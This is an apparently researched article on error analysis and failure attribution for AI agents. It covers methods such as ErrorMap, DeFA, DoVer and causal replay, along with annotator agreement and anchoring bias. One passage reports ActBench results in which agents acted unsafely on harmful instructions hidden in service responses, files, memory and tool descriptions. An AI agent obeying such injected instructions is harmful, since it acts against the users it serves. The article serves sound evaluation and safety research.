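| Factual error | 5.7% | Missing a mistake that is there | 0.7% |
| Incomplete reasoning | 5.0% | Other, or hard to analyse | 1.0% |

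ErrorMap examines only wrong answers, and correct answers may omit required elements too, so the table supports the claim about shares of errors but not the claim about rates. The shares also depend on the choice of datasets, 14 of which test whether a model can call software functions correctly.

The largest category depends heavily on the reference answers. For example, when asked what the drug Tasmar contains, GPT-4o named the active ingredient. The reference answer also listed 13 inactive ingredients, so ErrorMap recorded their omission as the error. None of the 17 categories is for a faulty question, reference answer or grader. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues expect the first stage to filter out most answers that a grader wrongly counted as errors, but they don't report how many it catches.

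Most of the validation used another language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as a judge. It accepted about 91% of the diagnoses. Given a choice between an error's assigned category and a random alternative, it chose the assigned one 92% of the time, though guessing would score 50% and a random alternative is often easy to rule out. The categories covered 95.2% of the errors. These results are good signs that the diagnoses are plausible, but the judge could not check whether correcting an error would have led to the right answer.

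A test with reworded prompts is more revealing. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues ran the diagnoses again with different instructions and compared 100 cases by hand. In a quarter of them, the two diagnoses named different errors. Both errors may be real, but at most one can be the first major error. If the judge accepts 91% of diagnoses under either wording, it rejects at least one diagnosis in at most 18% of the cases, so it accepts two that disagree in at least 7%.

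The categories were more stable. With reworded prompts and a larger sample, 88% of the categories matched the original ones. A smaller model with half the original sample recovered only 52% of them, though these included eight of the ten most common. On the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the share of errors ErrorMap assigned to each category also resembled the shares from an earlier manual analysis. This similarity supports the overall distribution of errors more than any single diagnosis, because two analyses can produce similar totals while disagreeing about many individual errors.

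### What a transcript leaves out

Sometimes a transcript contains enough information to identify the cause. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which agents had to count the films common to two box-office rankings. One agent retrieved the right table at step 12. At step 16 another agent left *Demon Slayer* out of the comparison, and the final answer was five instead of six. Only counting remained after step 16, so a reader can work out that including the film would have given the right answer.

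In most runs, however, the agent still has decisions to make after the mistake. It might have noticed the mistake and recovered, or made a different one later. A reader who identifies the first major error can show that a statement is false and that later steps relied on it, but can only guess how the run would have continued without the error.

Language models can also reason without writing the reasoning down. The first mistake in the text may come after the one that caused the failure, or the text may justify an answer the model reached in another way. For example, a model that ranks the lines in a chart by their order in the legend could still write that it compared their heights. A reader would look for a misread height and might well find one, even though the ranking came from the legend. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge that a model's output gives only a partial view of what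 happens inside it.

Many agent transcripts also record what each agent wrote but not all the context it was given. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) mentions TraceElephant, a collection of runs that stores this context for every step. The fault may also lie outside the agent. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) set aside 12 of 100 failed runs because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. A program that must name a faulty step in every failed run would have wrongly attributed those 12 failures to the agent.

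Lists of failure types for agents have the same limits as ErrorAtlas. MAST, a list published in 2025, divides the failures of multi-agent systems into 14 types, including breakdowns in coordination and failures to check results. The types were derived from 150 traces, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that MAST covers more than 1,600. But Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that failures to check results also appear frequently in successful runs. Finding one in a failed run is therefore weak evidence that it caused the failure.

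### Naming the step that went wrong

Failure attribution means naming the step or component that made an agent's run fail. Researchers usually look for the decisive error, the earliest mistaken step whose correction would have made the run succeed. The 2025 benchmark Who&When contains 184 failed runs in which people marked this step. Of these, 126 have at most ten turns. The other 58 average 52 turns, and the longest has 130.

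According to Shah, the best accuracy at identifying the exact step was only about 14%. Picking a step at random would score at least 7%, because most of the runs are short. In *AgenTracer* (2025), without the correct answer to the task, DeepSeek-R1 found the exact step in 29.5% of the short runs but only 6.9% of the long ones.

Newer methods do much better. DeFA, by Deng and colleagues, first maps which steps used information from which earlier steps. It then looks for suspicious steps, traces where their mistakes came from and what they affected, and uses a language model to choose the decisive step. The table compares DeFA with simply giving a language model the whole trace in one prompt. Both methods use the model GLM-5.2. The last two columns cover 300 text runs from Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark.

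| Accuracy | Who&When, simple reading | Who&When, DeFA | Pro, simple reading | Pro, DeFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact step | 17.9% | 52.7% | 69.7% | 80.3% |
| Within one step | 46.7% | 57.1% | 80.0% | 89.3% |
| Within three steps | 68.5% | 71.7% | 89.3% | 95.3% |

Tracing how errors spread seems to account for much of DeFA's advantage. When Deng and colleagues removed the traced links from the final prompt but kept the same candidate steps, exact accuracy on Who&When fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. But in runs of 33 to 130 steps, even the full method found the exact step only 17.2% of the time. People take longest to read these runs, so an automatic answer would save the most work there.

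The scores for near misses are less impressive than they look. In a ten-step run, a method that always names step 5 is within three steps of the correct answer for seven of the ten possible positions. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) argues more generally that the position of the labelled step is the main confounder in these tests, so it reports how much a method improves on a guess based on position alone.

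Some of the early failures may have had little to do with understanding the run. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added step numbers to the traces and a short reminder of the instructions that the human annotators had followed, and GPT-4o's accuracy on the long runs rose from 6% to 24%. The simple method in the table also gains almost 29 points when answers that are one step off count as correct, so it often names a step next to the right one.

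The reference labels can also be doubtful. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 Who&When runs and considered the label uncertain in 14, some of which had more than one problem. In nine, the agents had tried several plans, each with its own mistake. In five, two agents shared the fault, and in seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 agreed with 53% of the labels the reviewers considered certain and 7% of the uncertain ones. However, the reviewers had compared the labels with the models' answers, which may have made them more likely to doubt a label that the models had missed.

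### Failures with a planted cause

*Who&When Pro* (2026) creates failures whose cause is known. Its developers replay a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, insert one error there, such as an invented fact or a wrong setting for a tool, and let the agent continue. If the run fails, they keep it and record the inserted error as the cause. The benchmark contains 12,326 such runs, and *ReCast* (2026) lists 18 types of error in it.

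This is much better evidence than an annotator's opinion, but one success followed by one failure doesn't prove that the inserted error caused the failure. An agent that succeeded once may fail the next time for other reasons. Suppose half of the inserted errors are harmless, 20% of runs fail after a harmless error, and 90% fail after a harmful one. Out of 100 runs, 10 with a harmless error and 45 with a harmful one would fail, so the label would be wrong in 10 of the 55 failed runs, or 18%. Continuing the same runs several times without an inserted error would show how large this problem is.

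Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. They occur in tasks that the agent could solve, whereas many natural failures occur because the task is too hard or because several small mistakes add up. The selection also leaves out errors that the agent noticed and corrected. An inserted sentence may not sound like the rest of the agent's writing, which would make it easier to spot.

The results in the table fit this concern, since simple reading found the exact step in 70% of the Pro runs but only 18% of the older ones. Shorter runs and clearer labels could explain part of the difference. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves single-agent runs out of its test because methods already get nearly all of them right. A method with 80% accuracy on planted errors therefore may not be right about 80% of natural failures.

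### Running the agent again

A more direct way to test a suspected step is to change it and let the agent continue. Shah's method, Causal Agent Replay, goes back to a step, has the agent decide again, and lets it finish the run. It repeats this many times because the agent may decide differently each time. If the new runs fail much less often, the original decision mattered.

When the agent redoes a step, it also redoes all its later decisions, so an irrelevant early step can seem important because a later, decisive step happened to turn out differently. Shah's rule is to blame the latest step at which deciding again still makes a difference, which avoids this problem.

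The rule is less useful when two steps cause a failure together. Shah tested the method on an artificial three-step run that fails only if the first two steps both go wrong. He calculates a total effect of 0.91, which implies that each of these steps goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent decides again. The chance of failure then depends on which original decisions stay fixed.

| Original decisions kept | Chance of failure |
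|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| Only the first | 0.3 |
| Only the second | 0.3 |
| Both | 1 |

The Shapley value averages the first step's effect when the second decision varies and when it stays fixed:

share of the first step = ½ × (0.3 − 0.09) + ½ × (1 − 0.3) = 0.455

The second step has the same share, and the two steps together account for the whole difference between certain failure and a 9% chance of failure. The program's estimates for them were close, at 0.44 and 0.45, and its estimate for the third step was almost zero.

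Testing one step at a time gives a different answer. Going back to the first step means repeating both decisions, which cuts the chance of failure from 1 to 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Going back to the second step cuts it to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. The two effects add up to 1.61, more than the total effect of 0.91. The latest-step rule assigns the failure to the second step alone. The Shapley value is the better summary here, but Shah tested both approaches only on artificial runs. In a real run, the second decision usually depends on the first, and the probabilities are unknown.

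CausalFlow, a method by Bonagiri and colleagues, corrects each step instead of repeating it. For many of these repairs, a model only predicted the outcome. The researchers checked samples from two web-browsing benchmarks by hand and judged 91% and 86% of the predicted successes to be correct.

A greater concern is that the model writing the corrections had the reference answer. When Bonagiri and colleagues removed the answer, results on a set of hard search questions fell by 21 percentage points. CausalFlow had repaired only 21.9% of the failures on that set, so nearly all of those repairs may have depended on the answer. The prompt told the model not to use the answer directly, but a model that has seen the answer can easily steer a run towards it from almost any step, and the repair would then succeed even if that step was not at fault. On arithmetic and programming tasks, removing the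 answer made little difference or slightly improved the results.

### How many hypotheses survive a test

DoVer ("do then verify") tests explanations that a language model proposes after reading a trace. It first divides the run into attempts, each beginning with a new plan. For each attempt, a language model names a suspect step and writes a change to the plan or to the lead agent's instructions. DoVer restores the run at that point, makes the change, and runs the agents from there three times. It then sorts the hypotheses as follows.

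- Confirmed: at least two of the three runs succeed.
- Partly confirmed: fewer succeed, but at least two carry out the change and get more than 20% further through the task.
- Refuted: fewer than two succeed, and at least two carry out the change but get no more than 20% further.
- Undecided: all other cases, mostly because the agents did not carry out the change.

Ma and colleagues tested 234 hypotheses on three sets of tasks that require looking up information, mostly on the web.

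| Tasks | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
| GAIA, easiest level | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |
| Total | 49 | 16 | 46 | 123 |

More than half of the hypotheses remained undecided, and the tests refuted 46 of the other 111 (41%). That is a high rate for explanations that a developer might otherwise have acted on. GPT-4o proposed the hypotheses, and a newer model would probably do better.

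In one refuted case, the task was to find a train's arrival time. The hypothesis was that the browsing agent had failed to find a data file, but the trace showed that the agent had already opened the file. Telling it to open the file again didn't help. In an undecided case, DoVer told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool to do this, so the test could not show whether the hypothesis was right.

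Even the confirmed hypotheses need some caution because DoVer has no control edit, and the agents might have succeeded on another try from the same point without any change. Requiring two successes out of three makes such lucky confirmations less likely. If every new try had a 10% chance of success whatever DoVer changed, it would confirm about 3% of hypotheses by luck, compared with 27% under CausalFlow's looser rule of one success in three. The refutations are also uncertain, since a hypothesis may have identified the right step but proposed a poor repair.

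Ma and colleagues found that several changes could each repair the same failed run. They conclude that asking which single step was faulty is often the wrong question, and they judge DoVer by whether it repairs the run.

### Do restored runs behave like the original?

Pakhomov and Nijkamp want stronger evidence for any claim that something in an agent's history caused its failure. Under their standard, the analyst should restore the agent partway through its run, change only the suspected part of the history, and let it continue. The analyst should also measure whether the restored run behaves like the original when nothing is changed.

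They object mainly that labels from finished transcripts capture only what accompanies failure. They cite an experiment in which researchers took a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning and attributed it, word for word, to a user or a tool. The models then corrected it 23 to 93 percentage points more often. A reader who saw only the original transcripts could have identified the wrong claim but could not have learned how much its apparent source mattered.

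They also describe an analysis of their own that went wrong. ActBench is a safety benchmark in which harmful instructions reach agents through different channels. Of the runs in which agents acted unsafely, 84.9% involved instructions hidden in responses from online services. That looks like a serious weakness, but 84.6% of the labelled tasks delivered the instructions this way. The rates of unsafe behaviour were almost the same:

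- service responses: 7,810 of 13,500 runs, or 57.9%
- local files, memory and tool descriptions: 1,389 of 2,460 runs, or 56.5%

After adjusting for the type of attack and the risky behaviour, Pakhomov and Nijkamp estimated an odds ratio of 1.15, where 1 means no difference. The interval ran from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data don't show which channel is more dangerous.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp's second test examines the methods that rerun agents. They took 24 saved states from a benchmark in which tools sometimes fail at random, and restored each state five times. A fixed script chose the next actions, so no language model was involved. The five runs from each state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

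The saved states left out the computer's position in its sequence of random numbers. The original run was partway through the sequence, while every copy started again from the beginning. All five copies therefore had the same tool failures, which were often not the failures in the original run, so comparing copies with each other would never have exposed the fault. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the position too, all 24 states matched.

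The practical effect of this fault is still unclear. The final grade did not change in any of the 24 states, because the script retried a tool until it worked. A language model might instead change its plan when a tool fails, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test this. Their result is a good reason to check restored runs against the original, but it is not yet enough to dismiss findings from DoVer or CausalFlow.

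It may be impossible to repeat a run exactly when the model runs on a provider's computers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to one such model with the same random seed, and none of the four repeated answers they could compare matched. On a system they controlled, all 34 repeated answers matched. An analyst who uses a hosted model therefore has to run both the changed and the unchanged version many times and compare how often each fails.

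### Weighing the cost

This kind of evidence takes a lot of computation. If an analyst repeats each of 50 decisions in a run 20 times, the 1,000 continuations each cover half the run on average, so explaining one failure takes about as much work as 500 full runs. By comparison, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues analysed some 7,000 errors with about 7,200 model calls, which took roughly three hours. Rerunning an agent is also harder when its tools send messages or move money, because the rerun would repeat those actions. Shah's demonstrations avoid this by using imitation tools.

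Pakhomov and Nijkamp have proposed, but not run, an experiment that illustrates the problem. It would compare eight versions of an agent's history at 288 points, with three repetitions each, for a total of 6,912 continuations. They estimate that it would reliably detect only differences in success rate of at least 8 to 10 percentage points.

An analyst may rely on a program that reads transcripts, without testing every explanation, if someone has tested the program on representative failures whose causes are known from interventions. For example, the analyst could choose 50 explanations at random and test each by running the agent again. If the tests confirm 40, the program's accuracy is probably between 67% and 89%. This is a sensible compromise for a developer with thousands of failures, as long as the tests can show whether most of the 50 explanations are correct. DoVer could do this for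 fewer than half of the explanations it tested.

Reading transcripts is also useful even when it proves nothing about any single run. Ma and colleagues read the traces of DoVer's undecided cases and noticed that the browsing agent could not jump to the bottom of a page and had trouble with PDF files. After they fixed both problems, DoVer repaired three runs that it had previously left undecided. Deng and colleagues used DeFA's diagnoses to improve the written instructions that agents follow in spreadsheet tasks. Success rates were 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with another method of analysing the same kinds of failure. Nobody tested whether each diagnosis was correct, but diagnoses that are right often enough may be all a developer needs if they can check the result on new tasks.

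## How human analysts should confirm, refute or extend an explanation

A developer who only wants better instructions for an agent can tolerate some wrong diagnoses, but an analyst whose decision will lead a company to retrain a model or delete test questions needs to know whether a particular explanation is right. Experiments provide much of the evidence, but a person still has to decide what the explanation means, what would count against it and when the evidence is good enough. A sound procedure has six steps.

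1. Restate the explanation so that it could turn out to be false.
2. Before looking at new cases, write down what result would refute it.
3. Look for cases that contradict it.
4. Judge a sample of cases without seeing the program's explanation.
5. Have a second analyst judge the same sample independently.
6. Record a verdict, together with the evidence for it.

An analyst who has restated the explanation can no longer judge cases blind. Either the analyst reads a sample before opening the program's report, or two colleagues who haven't seen the explanation judge the cases.

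### Making the explanation precise enough to fail

Almost any result could fit the explanation "The model struggles with counting", because it doesn't define which questions involve counting or how much worse the model has to be on them. A testable version is "On questions that ask how many objects a photograph shows, the model's accuracy is at least 10 points lower than its overall accuracy." The analyst can then state in advance that a gap clearly below 10 points would refute it.

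Experts can disagree about what a description covers even when they feel sure they understand it. Wu and colleagues found this in a user study of Errudite with ten people who had built question-answering models, four of them graduate students and six of them researchers or engineers from industry. The participants read how BiDAF's developers had sorted 50 of its errors into types by hand, then wrote queries to find every error of two of these types in the full data.

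| Error type | Average share of all errors | Standard deviation | Confidence in the match, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecise answer boundaries | 30.9% | 10.5 points | 4.8 |
| Needs several sentences | 13.5% | 8.3 points | 2.8 |

In a boundary error, the model finds roughly the right words but starts or stops in the wrong place. Participants defined these errors differently, and their groups ranged from 13.8% to 45.2% of all errors. One participant allowed up to two wrong words at each end and got 22.1%. Another required an F1 score above 0.7, calculated from the words shared by the model's answer and the correct one, and got 13.8%.

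Suppose the right answer is "Murray Gold" and the model answers "composer Murray Gold in 2005". This answer fits the two-word rule, but its F1 score is only 0.57. If the model drops the first three words of a ten-word answer, the F1 score is 0.82, but the error breaks the rule.

The participants were right to be unsure about the "several sentences" type, which they found vague. Their high confidence about boundary errors seems to have reflected how clear the description felt, not whether others would read it the same way. A study of ten people and one model is too small to show how large such differences usually are. But a threefold difference makes a statement such as "a third of the errors are boundary errors" nearly meaningless without the query that produced it.

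### Looking for cases that contradict it

Reading more wrong answers to counting questions will turn up plenty of cases that fit the counting explanation, but most will fit its rivals too. Wu and colleagues warn that spot-checking errors in this way can lead to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Other cases are more informative:

- Counting questions in different words, such as "What is the number of ducks?" If the model answers these correctly, the phrase "how many" may be the problem.
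- "How many" questions that need no counting, such as "How many wheels does a bicycle have?" If the model gets these wrong too, counting can't be the whole explanation.
- Counting questions that the model gets right, which may reveal a condition the program missed.

Suppose the model answers 83% of all questions correctly. The analyst gathers 400 new counting questions, has people check the reference answers, and finds that the model gets 264 right, or 66%. The gap is 17 points, with an interval of roughly 12 to 22, which confirms the claim. The analyst then notices that most of the photographs in the correctly answered questions show only a few objects.

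| Objects to count | Questions | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One to four | 200 | 164 (82%) | 1 point |
| Five or more | 200 | 100 (50%) | 33 points |

The original claim is still true, but a developer who relied on it might waste half of the new training examples on small numbers. "The model fails when it has to count five or more objects" is more useful. But the analyst chose that boundary after seeing these results, so they need to test the narrower claim on new questions.

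Analysts can also overreact to evidence against an explanation. Participants in the Errudite study who had blamed distractors rejected or revised that idea after counting how often BiDAF answered correctly despite them. But removing the distractor corrected nearly half of the errors in Wu and colleagues' own test, so dismissing distractors as a cause would have been premature.

### How suggestions change people's judgements

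Blind judging matters because a plausible suggestion strongly affects what people see. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, a preregistered experiment with 410 online workers. In the main part, five workers read each of 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination, and chose which of 20 themes applied. Some workers saw themes suggested by GPT-4, and others saw none.

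| | No suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's themes that at least three of five workers chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's themes that all five workers chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 score, graded against the workers' labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The ranges cover three ways of displaying the suggestions, one of which disclosed that they came from AI. GPT-4's own labels were the same throughout, so its score rose entirely because the workers' answers changed. The theme "basing decisions on data" went from 4 excerpts to 19, which would change an analyst's view of why people got vaccinated. Workers with suggestions also reported more confidence but were no faster.

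Some of the suggestions may have been good, since the themes are open to interpretation and there was no independent right answer. Schroeder and colleagues also caution that experts may be less easily influenced than online workers. Still, explaining an error is a similar task, because several explanations of the same failure often seem reasonable. An analyst who starts from the program's explanation and finds that it fits learns little about whether another would fit equally well.

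Replacing the second analyst with a language model doesn't solve the problem. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on 222 messages that an older classifier had mislabelled. When GPT-4.1 did not see the old label, it corrected 21.6% of the mistakes and repeated 65.8%. When it saw the old label, it corrected only 11.3% and repeated 81.5%. The 65.8% shows that one model can repeat most of another's mistakes even without seeing its answers.

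Language models can also write plausible explanations for incompatible conclusions. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) gave four models 500 pairs of sentences and asked them to explain why the second sentence followed from the first, why it contradicted the first, and why it did neither. The models could decline to explain any of these three labels if it had no reasonable justification. Three of the models explained practically every label for every pair, whereas human experts explained an average of 1.76 labels per pair.

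The models then rated their own explanations from 0 to 1. Llama-3.1-8B's ratings averaged 0.80 when it rated each explanation alone, but 0.50 when it saw all its explanations for the pair together. The other three models also gave lower ratings when they could compare explanations. It would be sensible to let human reviewers compare too, by showing them at least one rival explanation whenever they have to see the program's. Schroeder and colleagues also suggest offering alternatives, but did not test this.

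Blind judging can't make up for missing knowledge of the subject. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of a planning agent that chooses an obsolete programming interface. A second agent writes code for that interface as instructed, and a third reports that the code doesn't work. A reader who doesn't know the interface is obsolete will probably blame the second agent, while one who does will blame the planner, unless the planner was given outdated documentation.

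### What agreement between analysts measures

Suppose two analysts independently judge 100 errors, answering yes or no to "Did the model miscount?"

| | Second analyst: yes | Second analyst: no |
|---|---|---|
| First analyst: yes | 60 | 10 |
| First analyst: no | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 80 cases, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Each analyst says yes 70% of the time, so two people who answered at random in those proportions would agree on

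0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

of the cases. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the analysts achieved:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. With 100 cases, a simple approximation gives a wide 95% interval of about 0.34 to 0.71.

Higher raw agreement can come with a lower kappa. Jarmak gives an example in which two graders both pass 85 cases, both fail 5 and disagree on 10. They agree on 90% of the cases but would agree on 82% by chance alone, so kappa is only 0.44. If both graders pass every case, they agree on 100%, but kappa is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero. A sample with very few failures therefore provides little evidence of whether analysts can recognise one.

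Low agreement may be caused by the categories rather than the analysts. In *What works (and what doesn’t) when automating error analysis* (2025), Atla, a company that sells tools for finding agents' errors, reports asking experts to review about 50 failed agent runs. It measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has a similar scale to kappa. The experts agreed closely on which steps were wrong (0.865), but hardly at all on the type of error when they had to choose from a fixed list (0.094). When they described the errors in their own words and Atla grouped the descriptions by meaning, agreement was 0.759.

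When analysts can't apply an explanation consistently, they should therefore read the cases they disagreed on before discarding the explanation. If most of the 20 disputed cases in the counting example involve half-hidden objects, the definition needs a rule for those. Jarmak recommends keeping the original judgements when a definition changes. The analysts should then measure agreement again on new cases, since they have already discussed the old ones.

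High agreement doesn't prove that the analysts are right. Suppose the two analysts accept the program's suggestions without checking them in half of the cases and judge the other half as before. If the suggestions are also "yes" 70% of the time, total agreement rises from 80% to 90% and kappa from 0.52 to 0.76. This would happen even if every accepted suggestion were wrong.

Agreement about a cause also does not replace testing it. Jarmak discusses a list of 41 kinds of agent failure. The best automated judge reached a kappa of 0.76 with human labels, which Jarmak treats as good evidence that the labels are reproducible, but not as good evidence that they identify true causes.

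### What each verdict requires

Since an explanation can make three different claims, the evidence an analyst needs depends on the claim.

| Claim | Confirm | Refute | Leave undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing: these errors have the property | Independent analysts find it in nearly all of them | They find that many lack it | They can't agree on which errors have it |
| Rate: the model errs more often on such cases | On fresh, checked cases, the whole interval for the gap lies above the chosen threshold | The whole interval lies below the threshold | The interval includes the threshold |
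| Cause: the property makes the model err | Changing only the property changes the error rate more than a control edit does | A test sensitive enough to find an effect that matters finds none | The edit had side effects, there were too few cases, or another cause could hide the effect |

An analyst can reach different verdicts on different claims within one explanation. In the counting example, the rate claim has passed, but nobody has tested the cause. Objects may also be smaller in crowded photographs, so the size of the ducks might cause the errors instead of their number. An analyst could test this by removing some ducks from crowded photographs without resizing the remaining ones, and comparing the results with those from a control edit.

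"Undecided" is also the right verdict when the records don't contain the information needed to choose between rival causes. Jarmak advises stating which missing observation would have settled the question. In the example of the obsolete interface, that could be a copy of the documentation the planner received. The developer can then save this information in future runs to make similar failures easier to explain. An undecided explanation may still justify a simple, reversible precaution, such as having people check counts of five or more.

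A verdict is useful to others only if they can see how the analyst reached it. The record should contain:

- the exact claim, with the query or rule that decides which cases fit
- the version of the model and the data on which the analyst tested it
- the threshold chosen in advance
- the results for and against the claim, including those of any control edit
- the rival explanations considered, and why the analyst rejected them or couldn't
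- the analyst's name and degree of confidence

Jarmak asks for a similar record of an agent's failure and recommends keeping the program's proposal separate from the conclusion a person has signed. Otherwise someone who later searches the records may mistake an automatic guess for a finding. Keeping such detailed records would be excessive for every minor failure, and Jarmak accepts a tentative automatic label where little depends on it.

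### What an analyst can add

The "when" questions in Hedderich and colleagues' study show how a person can extend an explanation. PREMISE could separate the easy answers, such as "daytime", from the hard ones, such as "afternoon", only because people had wondered whether the answers mattered and added them to the data.

A preference for certain answers could produce much the same split, even if the hard answers are no harder to recognise in a photograph. In Visual7W, the model chooses from four options. If it tended to pick "daytime" whenever that was available, it would be right when the answer was "daytime" and often wrong when it was "afternoon", however clear the light in the photograph. An analyst could check which wrong options the model chose for the hard questions, then test the preference directly by replacing "daytime" with another wrong option in those questions.

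Hedderich and colleagues also applied PREMISE to LXMERT, a newer model with 70% accuracy, compared with Visual7W's 54%. Both models had trouble with counting questions, but PREMISE found patterns about colour and position only in Visual7W's errors. They cautiously infer that LXMERT handles colour and position better. However, the two models performed different versions of the task, and PREMISE may omit a pattern because there are too few errors to justify it. Comparing the models' error rates on questions about colour would test this more directly.

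### Should people read the failures first?

Practitioners disagree about how much of this work to automate. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach engineers to evaluate AI products, recommend in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals* (2025) that a subject expert read at least 30 traces and write free-form notes on them before seeing any suggestions from an AI agent. The agent then searches for more examples of the problems in the notes, and the expert accepts or rejects each one. The expert and the agent continue until they stop finding new problems in new traces, with about 100 traces as a guide.

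A longer guide on the same site, hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, explains that an agent's early guesses can bias the reader, who may then miss failures that depend on knowing the product. It also describes "criteria drift", in which people change their idea of a good result as they read. For example, a support agent may hand every refund request to a human, as company policy requires. A program that compares the agent's behaviour with the policy would find nothing wrong, and perhaps only someone who reads the conversations would notice how frustrating this is for customers.

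The guide presents these recommendations as opinions from practice, and the numbers are rules of thumb. If a problem occurs in 5% of traces, 30 random traces have a 21% chance of containing no examples, compared with 0.6% for 100 traces. Thirty traces are therefore enough for an expert to form an independent view, but not to find every important problem. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes a tool of Shankar's that helps reviewers find the remaining problems. As the reviewer writes notes, an agent updates the list of problems, checks earlier traces for each new problem and chooses what the reviewer should look at next.

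In *Claude's new auto eval tool*, Husain (2026) tried a more automatic approach from Anthropic on conversations with an apartment-leasing assistant. The tool was better at finding problems in a single attempt than any other tool Husain had seen. But it asked users to choose a problem to measure before they had read any conversations, and recommended the rules for transferring calls. It later asked whether they would have scored any case differently, without showing them enough to judge. A person can therefore approve every step without having checked anything, although this was one trial on one product and the tool's author has promised changes.

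Atla argues for more automation. Its program writes a criticism of each suspicious step, groups similar criticisms and describes each group. Experts who reviewed its output agreed with 88.5% of the locations it flagged and 64.3% of its criticisms. A language model also recognised 72% of failed runs when given step-by-step notes, compared with 55% when it judged the whole trace at once.

These results support using the program to find errors more than to explain them. The experts rejected over a third of the criticisms, and may have accepted others too readily because they saw the program's opinion first. Atla also tuned the program to err towards flagging too much, and doesn't report how many successful runs the model wrongly marked as failures. Without that number, readers can't tell how well the model distinguishes failures from successes, because it could catch every failure by marking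 every run as one.

Zuo and colleagues provide evidence that doesn't depend on what reviewers find convincing. Their method treats a label as wrong if a language model rejects all the explanations written for it. Removing these labels from training data improved models more than removing the labels that human experts had rejected. This result strongly supports automatic data cleaning, but it only shows that removing the whole set of labels helped. An analyst who wants to know whether a particular label is wrong still has to check it.

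Jarmak, by contrast, argues that a named person should approve any diagnosis that changes a repair, a reported result or who bears responsibility. One reason given is that automatic failure attribution is inaccurate. The best method Jarmak cites found the exact step responsible for a failure only 36.2% of the time, but DeFA has since done better. Jarmak's stronger argument is that someone has to answer for the decision even if the program is usually right.

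The two sides agree on a good deal. Husain and Shankar let an agent do most of the searching after the first 30 traces, and Atla still wants people to inspect traces. They differ mainly on whether a person should form a view before seeing the program's. Schroeder and colleagues' results support reading first, and reading 30 traces takes little work for an independent opinion. A direct test would give two groups of analysts the same failures, let only one group read them before seeing suggestions, and compare how many of each group's explanations were confirmed by testing. Neither Atla nor Husain and Shankar report such a comparison.

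### Which steps need a person

Reading first helps people notice problems, but it doesn't establish causes. hamel.dev advises reviewers to describe what went wrong and wait to ask why until they have decided which problems to fix. Automated reruns such as DoVer's give better evidence about a cause than careful reading does, as long as they include a control.

| Task | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Decide what counts as a failure | A person who knows the users and the subject |
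| Propose explanations | A program, a person or both |
| Choose the definition and the threshold | A person, because they depend on what the developer will do with the result |
| Count the errors and correct answers that fit | A program, with people checking a sample of its decisions |
| Check doubtful reference answers | People who know the subject and haven't seen the model's answer |
| Test whether changing the suspected cause changes the errors | A sound experiment with a control |
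| Check that an edit changed nothing else | A program if it redraws the input from data, otherwise a person with a sample of the edits |
| Approve a verdict with serious consequences | A named person |

People are still needed to choose the definition, because analysts can differ as much as those in the Errudite study did, and automating the choice would only hide it. Johnson and colleagues saw similar differences when several people described the same slice. Once the definition is fixed, a controlled experiment gives the same result regardless of who thought of the explanation. It could show, for example, that a support agent hands over every refund because of one line in its instructions, but not whether the company should remove that line.
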